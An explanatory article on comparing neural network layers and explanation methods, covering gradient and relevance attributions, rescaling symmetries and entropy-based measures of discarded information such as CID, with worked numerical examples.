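# Architecture-independent measures for comparing layers and explanation methods in neural networks

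## What is being compared, and what would make the comparison fair?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each of which keeps some of what it receives and loses the rest. Researchers want to measure how much of the input each layer of a trained network still holds, and which parts. They also want to know which method for explaining a network's outputs works best. Both tasks need measurements that can be compared across networks. Architecture-independent measures are an attempt to provide them. Their definitions don't depend on any particular network component, so researchers can compute them for any layer of any network.

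Suppose two networks, AlexNet (2012) and VGG-16 (2014), are used to name the species of a bird in a photograph. AlexNet has eight layers of trained weights and VGG-16 has sixteen. Both receive a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. AlexNet's first layer turns these into about 290,000 numbers and VGG-16's first layer into about 3.2 million, while the last layer before the output has 4,096 in both networks. The photograph also shows a branch and some sky. A classifier has little use for them unless the habitat gives the species away, so a good network should discard them at some layer. We want to know which layers of each network still hold the branch and the sky. *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) addresses roughly this question for AlexNet and several VGG networks. Answering it requires a score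 that can be compared between, for example, AlexNet's third layer and VGG-16's ninth, and it is not obvious that such a score exists.

### Layers, features and attribution maps

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) represents a network as a chain of functions, f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾, one for each layer. The first l functions turn an input x into a vector h(x) of D activations, one for each unit of layer l. This vector is the layer's feature, and D is the layer's width. N inputs give a table with N rows and D columns, and many comparisons between layers start from two such tables for the same inputs.

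The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of derivatives ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ, with one column for each input pixel. Column i shows how the whole feature responds to a very small change in pixel i, and the squared length of the column is that pixel's local sensitivity. If h(x) = (3x₁, 4x₁ + x₂), the columns are (3, 4) and (0, 1), so the local sensitivities are 25 and 1.

An attribution map scores each input unit by how much it mattered, usually to one output (such as the network's score for "herring gull") and sometimes to a feature. Four families of methods produce most of these maps.

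Gradient-based methods start from the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. The simplest version uses the absolute value of that derivative as the pixel's score. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline image, often all black, to the real one, and multiplies the average by the difference in the pixel's value between the two images. The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images.

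Perturbation-based methods alter the input and run the network again. One slides a grey patch over the image and records how far the score for the correct class falls. This is easy to interpret but slow, and can take hours for a single image. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that the size of the patch also changes the resulting attribution map substantially.

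Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed (its activation times the connecting weight). It repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. In its basic form, the shares in each layer add up to the output score.

Shapley-value methods come from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are pixels. A pixel's Shapley value is the change in the network's output when that pixel is added to the picture, averaged over all possible orders of adding the pixels one at a time. An exact calculation needs the network's output for all 2ᵈ subsets of d input units, which is impractical beyond about twenty units, so practical versions use sampling. They also require choosing what an "absent" pixel looks like.

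### Information in bits

Several of the proposed measures replace such scores with quantities from information theory. The entropy of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the uncertainty about its value, in bits. Suppose X is one of four equally likely photographs, each showing a gull or a sparrow in front of sea or sky. Then H(X) = 2 bits. If a layer's feature S takes one value for gulls and another for sparrows, whatever the background, knowing S leaves two equally likely photographs, so the conditional entropy H(X|S) is 1 bit. The mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty, I(X;S) = H(X) − H(X|S), which is also 1 bit. The layer has kept the species and discarded the background. These quantities are the same whether the two values of S are 0 and 1 or 0 and 1,000.

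Real pixels and activations vary continuously, and there the sum becomes an integral over a probability density. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) variable with standard deviation σ the entropy is

H = log σ + ½ log(2πe).

With base-2 logarithms, that is about 2.05 bits for σ = 1, and every doubling of σ adds one bit. For σ = 0.1 it is about −1.27 bits. So a continuous entropy can be negative, and it depends on the unit of measurement. The same noise has about 8 bits more entropy on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 than on a scale of 0 to 1, so only differences between entropies measured on the same scale mean much. The entropies of independent variables add up, which is why Ma and colleagues can give each pixel its own entropy in both of their measures. Computational information discarding (CID) is the entropy of the largest input noise that leaves a feature almost unchanged, and reconstruction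 uncertainty (RU) is the entropy of the pictures that a decoder rebuilds from the feature.

### Three comparisons that need different things

The easiest case is that of two layers in one network. Each layer computes its feature from the layer before, so a later layer cannot know more about the photograph than an earlier one did. Information theory has a name for this, the data processing inequality. If a score for "information held" climbs from one layer to the next, it must be picking up something else, such as the size of the activations or how easy they are to read. (Networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past some layers, need more care, since a layer inside the bypassed stretch no longer has to hold everything that reaches later ones.)

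That check is unavailable between networks. AlexNet's fifth layer, for example, does not receive its input from any layer of VGG-16, so no theorem puts the two in order. It is also unclear which layers to pair up. The fifth of eight could correspond to the tenth of sixteen, or to whichever layer has a similar width. One might want to know how similar two layers are, or which of them holds more of the background. The measures that Klabunde and colleagues survey mostly return a degree of similarity, which does not show which of two dissimilar layers holds more of the background.

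Comparing explanation methods poses a different problem, because they produce maps and nobody has the true map to check them against. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients attributes ½ to each input with baseline (0, 0), but 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ with baseline (1, 0). Neither answer is a mistake, since each divides up the change in f from a different starting point. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. If two methods are also run on different networks, a difference in their scores may come from the networks rather than the methods.

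An attribution map for a network's output shows which parts of the input affected that output, not what a particular layer represents. A layer may represent a feature of the input in full detail even if later layers don't use it. The attribution literature has its own standard of comparability, implementation invariance, under which networks that compute the same function must receive the same map. This standard doesn't help compare layers, because two networks can compute the same function using quite different features.

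### What a measure may have to ignore

A comparison is fair if its result stays the same when something irrelevant changes. "Fair" here refers only to whether numbers are comparable, not to the fair treatment of people.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, divide the requirement into coherency and generality. A coherent method gives consistent explanations across neurons (in language models, positions in the text), layers and models. A general method is defined with few assumptions about the architecture or the task. Treating coherency across neurons, layers and models as three criteria and generality as a fourth, they fault gradient-based methods on three and LRP on all four. Some methods are not general because they are defined only for certain architectures. Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, needs a convolutional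 network, and guided backpropagation needs ReLU units, which output max(0, z).

A measure that gave every layer of every network a score of zero would satisfy both criteria, so a useful measure must also respond when something relevant changes. "Consistent" also needs a definition that specifies which changes should leave the score the same. There are several candidates for this set of changes, and each has a drawback.

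| Change to ignore | Reason to ignore it | What drops out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling, of a whole layer or of each unit separately | The next layer's weights can cancel it in a ReLU network | How strongly units respond, which matters for noise and for further training |
| Reordering of units | The numbering is arbitrary | Position, where it has a meaning: two output layers that are certain of different classes look identical |
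| Rotation of the feature space | Distances and angles between inputs survive it | Which single unit carries what |
| Any invertible linear map | A following linear layer can reverse it | Which directions of variation are large and which are tiny |
| Any invertible map at all | It destroys no information | How hard the information is to get back |
| Layer width | Designers choose it freely | Real differences in capacity |
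| Input size | A larger picture has more pixels to add up | The extra detail that a larger picture really contains |

The last row already limits the bird example. Ma and colleagues compare total CID only between networks that share a dataset and an input size, because the total is a sum over pixels and so depends on how many there are. Averaging per pixel would remove that dependence, but neighbouring pixels in a sharp photograph are nearly the same, so the average would not be a neutral basis for comparison either.

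A measurement of a layer can reflect the choice of coordinates rather than a property of the model. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, examined a standard statistical procedure for counting how many directions of variation in a layer stand out from chance. He changed the coordinates of the hidden layers of five language models without changing their outputs. In a simplified version of the test, the count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. Decisions based on the full procedure flipped at a median rate of 0.26, while none flipped when the procedure was rerun with new random seeds in the original coordinates.

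Which changes are harmless in this way depends on the network. Take a ReLU unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights a. Multiplying w and b by any positive number α and dividing a by α leaves the unit's contribution to the next layer unchanged (*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, 2026). Reordering the units together with their weights is also harmless. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) prove that reordering and positive rescaling, alone or combined, are the only linear changes that pass through the nonlinearity in ReLU layers. They also changed one layer's weights in a small image classifier, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after a reordering with rescaling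 than after a random rotation.

Other components allow other changes, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) list in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The sign of a tanh unit can be flipped, but the unit cannot be rescaled. The query and key vectors in an attention layer can be transformed by any invertible linear map, as long as the change to one cancels the change to the other. In transformers, the design behind most language models, Karasan finds that the hidden coordinates can be rotated freely if the model normalises its features by their root mean square (RMSNorm). If it also subtracts the mean (LayerNorm), only some rotations are allowed.

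This is a particular problem for architecture-independent measures, because a definition that mentions no components cannot have one rule for ReLU layers and another for RMSNorm transformers. To be fair to both, it has to ignore unit-by-unit rescaling as well as rotation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that such a measure must then ignore every invertible linear map, since each one breaks down into a rotation, a rescaling of each coordinate and another rotation (counting reflections as rotations). The paper also proves that a similarity score with this property cannot tell apart any two layers that have at least as many units as there are test inputs, as long as the inputs' features are linearly independent. Comparing VGG-16's first layer with another of the same size would therefore take more than three million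 photographs.

Kornblith and colleagues therefore argue that a similarity score should ignore only rotation and uniform scaling. They add that networks trained from different random starts have similar large directions of variation, so a score that ignores the size of those directions loses meaningful information. Raghu and colleagues had earlier argued for ignoring every invertible linear map, because the next linear layer could reverse it. The theorem does not apply to Kornblith's narrower requirement, but that requirement has a drawback in ReLU networks. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) notes that no measure that ignores only rotation, uniform scaling or reordering cancels a separate rescaling of each unit. Canonical correlation analysis cancels it exactly, because it ignores every invertible linear map. *Geometric Stability* (2026) proposes ignoring even less than Kornblith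 does, with a measure that disregards reordering and uniform scaling but is deliberately sensitive to rotation.

Guan and colleagues, at the opposite end of the table, tie coherency to equitability, the statistical idea that a measure of dependence should give equally noisy relationships equal scores, whatever their shape. *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient* (Kinney and Atwal, 2013) defines this strictly as D(x; y) = D(f(x); y) whenever y depends on x only through f(x). A measure that satisfies this definition, as mutual information does, must be unchanged by any invertible map of either variable, linear or not. The definition is disputed. Kinney and Atwal had criticized a rival measure, the maximal information coefficient, and its proponents replied in *Theoretical Foundations of Equitability and the Maximal Information Coefficient* (2014) that they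 had meant equitability as a matter of degree, so one measure can be more equitable than another without being perfectly equitable.

Under the strict version, an encrypted copy of the bird photograph scores as high as the photograph itself. The score is therefore suitable for checking whether information about the branch and the sky is still present in any form, but misleading about whether later layers can use it.

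## Why can the usual explanation scores mislead when layers are compared?

Gradients, Grad-CAM maps and LRP scores are easier to compute than mutual information, and existing software can produce all three. A researcher could compute one of these at every layer of AlexNet and VGG-16 to try to find which layers still hold information about the branch and the sky. Guan et al. and Ma et al. argue that such comparisons are unreliable, and both groups propose entropy-based measures instead. Their argument is strong against raw gradients at hidden layers. It is weaker against Grad-CAM, because the experiment they rely on should leave Grad-CAM unchanged. Their objection to LRP and Shapley values is mostly that these methods serve a different purpose.

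### Gradients depend on the scale of a layer's activations

Guan and colleagues open with a gradient-based map that has one row for each layer of a language model. The third row is the darkest, as if the input words contributed most to the third layer. They attribute this to that layer's parameters, which have larger absolute values than those of the other layers. By the data processing inequality, the map can't be showing how much of the input each layer holds. But the map alone doesn't prove that the larger weights make the row darker, because the third layer also computes something different from the second. To isolate the cause, we need two networks that compute the same thing with weights of different sizes.

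A two-layer ReLU network is enough to show the problem. If the hidden unit is h = ReLU(2x) and the output is y = 3h, then y = 6x for any positive x. Dividing the first weight by 4 and multiplying the second by 4 gives weights of 0.5 and 12, but the output is still 6x. The hidden unit also carries as much information about x as before, since we can recover x by dividing h by 0.5 instead of 2.

| At x = 1 | Weights 2 and 3 | Weights 0.5 and 12 |
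|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation h | 2 | 0.5 |
| Output y | 6 | 6 |
| Derivative of h with respect to x | 2 | 0.5 |
| Derivative of y with respect to h | 3 | 12 |
| h times the derivative of y with respect to h | 6 | 6 |
| Derivative of y with respect to x | 6 | 6 |

Guan and colleagues' gradient baseline differentiates a hidden state with respect to the input words. In this example, the corresponding derivative of h with respect to the input falls from 2 to 0.5. Ma and colleagues differentiate the output with respect to the feature, which here is h, and that derivative rises from 3 to 12. The same harmless change therefore makes the layer look less responsive to the input on one score and more important to the output on the other.

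Derivative-based scores can mislead when layers are compared because a derivative is a rate per unit, and a hidden activation has no natural unit. Ancona and colleagues model an investor's capital in ten years as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. If we count the first investment in cents instead of dollars, its derivative drops from 1.05 to 0.0105, but its contribution to C (the amount times the derivative) stays the same. Rescaling a hidden unit likewise changes its derivative but not its contribution.

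The rescaling example depends on ReLU. To compare layers, Guan and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier with four bidirectional LSTM layers. These are recurrent layers whose hidden states pass through tanh, which doesn't allow rescaling. A larger derivative there may therefore reflect a real difference in what the layer computes. But it still doesn't measure an amount of information, because the input can be fully recovered from the output of either a steep function or a shallow one.

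Gradients have another weakness, unrelated to scale. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the derivative at x = 2 is zero because the function is flat above x = 1. A gradient map at x = 2 would attribute none of this change to the input, even though the input alone caused it.

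### The VGG-16 experiment

Ma and colleagues tested the rescaling on a VGG-16 trained to classify birds. In pairs of neighbouring convolutional layers, they divided the first layer's weights and biases by 4 and multiplied the second layer's weights by 4. They report that the size of the baseline explanations depended on the size of the parameters, while their own two measures, CID and RU, did not change. One of the baselines was a gradient heatmap, computed as the square root of the summed squared derivatives of a class score with respect to the feature. Dividing a feature by 4 multiplies every value in such a heatmap by 4. If the pairs don't overlap, this happens only at the first layer of each pair, so a plot of gradient size against depth acquires steps caused only by the rescaling.

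The recipe in the 2022 version of the paper mistakenly multiplies the second layer's bias by 4 as well, which changes the output. The second layer computes W₂h + b₂. Replacing h with h/4 and W₂ with 4W₂ leaves their product unchanged, so b₂ needs no correction. Multiplying it by 4 adds 3b₂ to the result. If the small network above had an output bias of 1, its output at x = 1 would be 7, and the recipe would change it to 10.

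*Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the first version of the same paper, leaves the second bias unchanged, so the mistake entered during revision. *ElliCE* (2026), a paper on a different subject that needs the same symmetry, also leaves it unchanged. The argument against raw gradients still holds, because the correct transformation also multiplies them by 4. But the printed transformation doesn't support the claim that the network's output stays the same.

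The recipe also assumes that nothing between the two layers resets the scale. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) states the symmetry for ReLU networks of any depth, provided they have no normalisation layers. A normalisation layer after the first layer would undo the division by 4, so the multiplication by 4 would no longer cancel out. The original VGG-16 has no normalisation layers. In networks that have them, rescaling the normalisation layer's learned scale and shift usually achieves the same effect.

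*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) gives some reason to think that rescaling layers is a problem in practice. Some methods for compressing networks routinely rescale neighbouring layers, and engineers may then use gradients to decide what to remove. Kim studied transformers, where multiplying an attention head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c is one of the harmless changes described earlier. This change nevertheless divides the gradient for the query weights by c and multiplies the gradient for the key weights by c.

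In 66 tests on language-classification models, Kim ranked the heads of a layer by the size of their gradients before and after rescaling them. The rescaling never changed the models' predicted labels, but the two rankings shared a median of only one of their top three heads. In the most extreme case, Kim used each ranking to prune 22 heads from a sentiment classifier. The two lists of pruned heads differed in only four heads, but one pruned model reached 94.84% accuracy and the other 50.92%, about what guessing would give. Kim also proves that if every head has nonzero gradients, rescaling can produce any ranking.

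These gradients are taken with respect to weights, not activations, so the experiment is similar to Ma and colleagues' case but not the same. Kim also reports that evening out the paired weights in eight public models required factors between 0.837 and 1.077. A factor of 4 is therefore a stress test, well beyond the imbalance already present in those models. Still, even the mildest rescalings Kim tried changed the rankings. On a paraphrase-detection task, a mild rescaling led to pruned models whose accuracies differed by 17.89 percentage points.

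### Which scores survive rescaling

In the table above, activation times gradient stays at 6. This product stays constant for any ReLU unit because when the activation shrinks, the gradient grows by the same factor. This is true even if each unit has its own scaling factor.

Grad-CAM has the same property. For each channel of a convolutional layer, it averages the gradient of the class score over all positions and multiplies the channel's activations by that average. It then adds up the channels and sets negative values to zero. Dividing the layer by 4 multiplies the averages by 4, so the map doesn't change. CAM, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, multiplies the activations of the last convolutional layer by the output weights attached to them, so the rescaling cancels there too. Ma and colleagues nevertheless list both among the methods that fail because of the gradient's magnitude.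 A correct rescaling could not have changed the Grad-CAM values, but if they followed the procedure as printed in the 2022 version, the altered biases could have done so by changing the network's output.

Grad-CAM is a poor basis for comparing layers because its maps differ in size from layer to layer. VGG-16's first convolutional layer has 224 × 224 positions and its last has 14 × 14. If maps from these two layers had the same total, their average values per position would differ by a factor of 256. Grad-CAM also averages the gradient over positions, and in early layers positive and negative gradients at different positions can cancel. CAM is defined for only one layer, so comparing layers requires an adapted version.

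Attributions from the output back to the pixels are safer still. In the example, the derivative of y with respect to x is 6 in both networks because it depends only on the function from x to y. This is the implementation invariance that Sundararajan and colleagues require of attribution methods. Input gradients satisfy it because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever the intermediate steps. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because it uses only these gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also lists SHAP, the best-known set of methods for estimating Shapley values, as satisfying the requirement. It excludes LRP and its relative DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input.

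The counterexample for LRP uses two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner expressions of f and g differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both outputs are zero, so f and g are the same function. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. LRP works backwards from the output. In f, the final unit receives 3 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and −1 from the constant. If LRP divides the whole output between the two inputs in the proportion 3 to −1, their scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, an earlier unit subtracts the constant from x₁, so the final unit receives 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, and these become the scores.

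The severity of this problem depends on how LRP treats constants. If LRP leaves a constant's share with the constant instead of passing it to the inputs, x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets −1 in both networks. This agrees with a proof by Ancona and colleagues that a common version of LRP is the same as gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. However, the input scores then add up to 2, while the output is 1.

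Although LRP can fail implementation invariance in general, it passes the VGG-16 test, because dividing every contribution to a unit by 4 doesn't alter their proportions. (Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator for numerical stability, so the match is very close rather than exact.)

This protection does not extend to attributions that explain a hidden layer instead of the output. Guan and colleagues explained hidden states, which explains how Integrated Gradients could show no coherent pattern across layers in their supplement even though it satisfies implementation invariance. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients applied to h in the example gives x a score of 2 in one network and 0.5 in the other. LRP started from h gives the same two scores, and Guan and colleagues' LRP baseline also started from hidden states.

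The paper's evidence against these baselines is mostly visual. In the sentiment classifier, its own measure showed the words fading gradually from layer to layer, a perturbation method showed a similar but noisier pattern, and LRP and gradients showed no consistent trend. One would expect the total information to decline smoothly, but nobody knows the correct map for each word. A separate test had a clearer standard, because the network learned to reverse sequences of letters and the letters it needed at each step were known. The gradient and perturbation maps showed the expected pattern in that test, though less sharply than the new measure, and only LRP failed. However, the test compared time steps within a single layer, so differences in scale between layers could not affect the results.

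### Scores that have to add up to the output

Ma and colleagues object to SHAP for two reasons. First, Shapley values measure contributions to the output, not to a layer's feature. Second, they add up to the output score, so their size depends on the size of that score. Strictly, they add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output when every input unit is absent.

Because of this additivity, the total relevance is the same at every layer within one network, however much information a layer discards. For example, a network might have two positive inputs, a first layer that copies them and a second layer that outputs their sum. For the input (2, 1), the output is 3. LRP starts with a relevance of 3 at the output and divides it into 2 and 1 at the layer below, so every layer has a total of 3. But the second layer has lost information, since it also outputs 3 for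 the input (1, 2).

Activation times gradient behaves in the same way. In a ReLU network without biases, the products at any layer add up to the output. With biases, the totals differ between layers by the contribution of the biases in between, which does not measure how much of the photograph each layer preserves. Shapley values for pixels form a single map for the whole network, so they cannot be compared across layers. One could treat the units of a hidden layer as the players, but the payoff divided among them would still be the output.

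Between networks, the totals vary for reasons that may not matter. Classifiers usually convert class scores into probabilities using only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds 10 to an LRP total. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients stay the same, because the added constant cancels when they subtract the baseline output. Doubling all the scores still doubles their attributions. It also makes the classifier more confident, so whether the change is irrelevant depends on the question. Explaining the probability instead of the raw score puts networks on a common scale from 0 to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for outputs in that range.

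### Replacing pixels with chosen values

Perturbation methods don't need gradients, and those that measure a change in the output pass the rescaling test because they depend only on the network's function. Ma and colleagues discuss methods by Fong and Vedaldi (2017) and by Du and colleagues (2018), which they describe as deleting as much of the input as possible while keeping a layer's feature the same. But they point out that the values that replace the deleted input, which a person has to choose, are not always meaningless to the network.

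If the bird is a crow and its body is replaced with black, few pixels change, so the network's output hardly changes and the body seems unimportant. Replacing it with white would give a different result. Guan and colleagues make a related criticism of Du and colleagues' method: it perturbs the input in one hand-designed direction, when another might reveal more. They also object that the method assumes one can enlarge a feature map into an image, which makes no sense for text.

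The criticism is fair, but it applies to many methods. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients always gives a black pixel a score of zero. Other additive methods also need a reference point, and Sarpong and Commey list an all-zero input, the average input, a random training example and a blurred image among the common choices. The entropy-based measures replace hand-picked values with noise, but they still require choosing a noise distribution.

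When a method has to preserve a feature rather than the output, its result again depends on the layer's scale. If the method allows a fixed squared change in the feature, dividing the layer's values by 4 makes every squared change 16 times smaller, so the method allows far more deletion. Comparing layers this way requires setting the tolerance relative to each layer's scale.

### The defenders' reply, and what normalisation repairs

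A defender of these methods can reply that their inventors never offered them as measures of what a layer holds. Sundararajan and colleagues, and Ancona and colleagues in nearly the same terms, define an attribution as the contribution of each input to a prediction. If VGG-16's later layers ignore the sky, a score of zero for it is correct under that definition, whatever the third layer holds. Both groups of critics partly accept this distinction. Ma and colleagues classify CAM and Grad-CAM as measures of feature importance, and LRP, SHAP and gradients as pixel attribution. They list information discarding as a separate objective that only their own method pursues. Guan and colleagues distinguish a word's numerical contribution to the output from the amount of information about the word that a layer uses.

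The reply is convincing for LRP and Shapley values. Ma and colleagues complain that LRP cannot examine a network's capacity to memorise its input, which is true, but LRP is a method for explaining outputs, so this is not a defect. The reply is less convincing as a defence of plotting the size of hidden-layer gradients against depth and reading the curve as a fact about the network. Rescaling can raise or lower any point on that curve, so it would mislead even as a description of which layers matter to the output.

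Dividing each layer's gradient map by its mean removes the effect of a uniform rescaling. Ma and colleagues do this when they display maps from CAM, Grad-CAM and gradients side by side. But this normalisation doesn't help when units are scaled by different factors. Suppose two hidden units both have a gradient of 3, and someone divides the first unit's activation by 4 and compensates in the next layer. The gradients become 12 and 3, and dividing by their mean now gives 1.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 1.

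Multiplying by a quantity that scales the opposite way, as in activation times gradient, deals with both cases. For pruning, *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) multiplies a unit's variance by the squared length of its outgoing weights, which gives a product that rescaling doesn't change. In the example with weights 2 and 3, the product is 4 × 9 = 36 times the variance of x, and with weights 0.5 and 12 it is 0.25 × 144, which is also 36. Kim repairs the transformer rankings in a similar way, by multiplying the size of each block of weights by the size of its gradient, or by evening out the paired weights before measuring. In all 66 tests, both remedies picked the same top three heads before and after rescaling. Kim adds that a stable ranking can still be a bad guide to pruning, and pruning by the evened-out ranking sometimes removed heads that the model needed.

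For the bird photograph, normalised maps can show that a larger share of the map falls on the branch at one layer than at another, provided that the maps have comparable resolution and negative scores don't cancel positive ones in the total. They can't show how much of the branch either layer holds, because dividing by the mean gives every layer the same average. Measuring that amount requires a unit that is the same for all layers. CID takes this unit from the input by measuring input noise, so its results refer to pixel brightness for every layer.

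## How do entropy-based measures of discarded information work?

Entropy-based measures find how much random noise can be added to each pixel or word before a layer's feature changes noticeably, and express that amount as an entropy. In the bird photograph, if noise can turn the sky into static without noticeably changing the feature at one layer of VGG-16, that layer has largely discarded the sky's details. If even faint noise on the beak changes the feature, the layer still depends on the beak's details.

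Guan and colleagues developed the method for language models, and Ma and colleagues adapted it to images. Quanshi Zhang is the corresponding author on both papers. The two groups minimise nearly the same loss function but derive it from different arguments.

### From mutual information to noise on words

Guan and colleagues start with the mutual information between the input sentences X and a layer's hidden state S, which is H(X) − H(X|S). The entropy H(X) is the same for every layer of every network that reads the same sentences, so only H(X|S) differs. They define discarded information as H(X|S) and break it down from the whole corpus to a single sentence and then a single word.

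For the corpus, H(X|S) is an average over hidden states:

H(X|S) = ∫ p(s) H(X|s) ds

For one sentence x with hidden state s, the remaining uncertainty is

H(X|s) = −∫ p(x′|s) log p(x′|s) dx′

Here x′ ranges over all the sentences that could have produced s. If only x could have produced s, the entropy is at its minimum and the layer has kept all the information about x. If many sentences could have produced s, the probability is spread across them and the entropy is higher.

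For words, they assume independence, so that p(x|s) is a product of one factor per word. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

H(X|s) = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ|s)

Guan and colleagues describe this as independence between input words, but their proof requires the words to be independent given the hidden state, which is a stronger condition. Suppose the input is two coin flips and the hidden state is the number of heads. The flips are independent, but if we know there was exactly one head, seeing either coin tells us the other. The remaining uncertainty is then 1 bit, while adding the two coins' separate uncertainties gives 2 bits. Adding up entropies word by word can therefore overstate what a layer discards.

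The formula also requires p(xᵢ|s), the probability of each possible word given the hidden state, and nobody can calculate that for a deep network. This is where the noise comes in. A language model represents each word as a vector of K numbers, its embedding (K was 768 in the sentiment classifier with LSTM layers). Guan and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σᵢ to all K numbers of word i, and use the entropy of the noisy word in place of H(Xᵢ|s):

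H(X̃ᵢ|s) = (K/2) log(2πe) + K log σᵢ

They then choose the σ values that minimise

L(σ) = E‖Φ(x̃) − s‖² − λ Σᵢ H(X̃ᵢ|s)

where Φ is the part of the network that turns the input into the hidden state, x̃ is the noisy sentence, and E is an average over random draws of the noise. More noise lowers the loss by raising the entropy, but it also raises the loss by changing the hidden state. The positive constant λ sets the exchange rate between the two.

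The entropy term follows the maximum-entropy principle, which is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits the constraints. The justification for the squared distance is looser. The supplement says only that one can "roughly assume" that the probability of a noisy sentence given s falls off like a bell curve as its hidden state moves away from s. The log-probability is then a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance, so keeping the distance small amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation.

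For the actual computation, they drop the constants and divide the squared change by σ_S², the variance of the hidden state over the dataset:

L(σ) = −Σᵢ log σᵢ + (1/Kλ) · E‖Φ(x̃) − s‖² / σ_S²

This measures the change relative to the layer's own scale, so dividing all its activations by a constant does not change the loss. Guan and colleagues' published code estimates the variance from a sample of inputs, and its example uses 100.

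In the supplement's illustration, the sentence "It is very funny!" has a small σ for "funny", because a small change to that word would alter the hidden state, and large σs for "It" and "very". Microsoft's *Understand your NLP models*, a tutorial for the code, has an example we can check by hand. Its "layer" is a weighted sum of five word vectors, with fixed weights and 256 numbers in each vector.

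| Word | Weight | Fitted σ | Weight × σ, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.00315 | 0.0315 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.00157 | 0.0314 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.00634 | 0.0317 |
| 4 | −20 | 0.00157 | 0.0315 |
| 5 | −10 | 0.00313 | 0.0313 |

The last column is nearly constant, so each word's noise disturbs the output by about the same amount. A word with twice the weight can have only half as much noise. Halving σ lowers the entropy by one bit for each of the 256 numbers, so by this measure the layer discards 256 fewer bits of word 2 than of word 1.

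The fit is approximate. The code's instructions show another run of the same example, in which words 2 and 4 get 0.00181 and 0.00175. The exact solution would give them the same value, because their weights differ only in sign. The value for word 2 is also about 15% higher than in the table, which adds up to a difference of 53 bits over 256 numbers.

Guan and colleagues also use these probabilities to study which aspect of a word a layer uses. For "unhappiness", one aspect is "negative emotion", which they represent by a set of words from a database of concepts. They take the log-probability of the word given the hidden state and subtract the average log-probability of the words in the set. A low score means the layer hardly distinguishes the word from the others.

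If the probabilities come from the fitted Gaussian, this score simplifies to the average squared distance between the word's embedding and those in the set, divided by 2σᵢ². The distances are the same for every layer of a given model, so changing layers multiplies all of a word's concept scores by the same factor and can't change which concept ranks first.

### What the noise leaves out

The entropy of the noise differs from H(X|s), the quantity that the derivation started from. H(X|s) covers every input that leads to the same hidden state, including inputs that look nothing like the original, while the noise covers only inputs near the original. In the earlier example of four photographs, a gull in front of the sea and a gull in front of the sky produced the same feature, but adding Gaussian noise to one of these photographs would almost never produce the other.

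In 2019, Ma and colleagues noted that their measure of discarded information considers a small range of features around one sample. It is easier to compute than mutual information, which takes in the inputs and features of all samples. A score of this kind therefore describes how a layer treats small changes to one photograph, and researchers have to average over many photographs to describe the layer in general.

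### Computational information discarding

Ma and colleagues' argument for CID begins with the single photograph. They assume that a network represents a specific object by a narrow range of features around f = h(x). Many slightly different pictures x′ have features within that range, meaning that ‖h(x′) − f‖² ≤ ε for some small ε. CID is the entropy of these pictures. (The 2019 version calls the measure strict information discarding.)

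The exact set of pictures is unknown, so they approximate it with Gaussian noise around x. Gaussian noise is occasionally very large, so they require the feature to stay within the range only with a probability close to 1. Each pixel has its own standard deviation σᵢ, and the noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in the others. The entropy is then a sum over pixels:

CID = Σᵢ Hᵢ, where Hᵢ = log σᵢ + ½ log(2πe)

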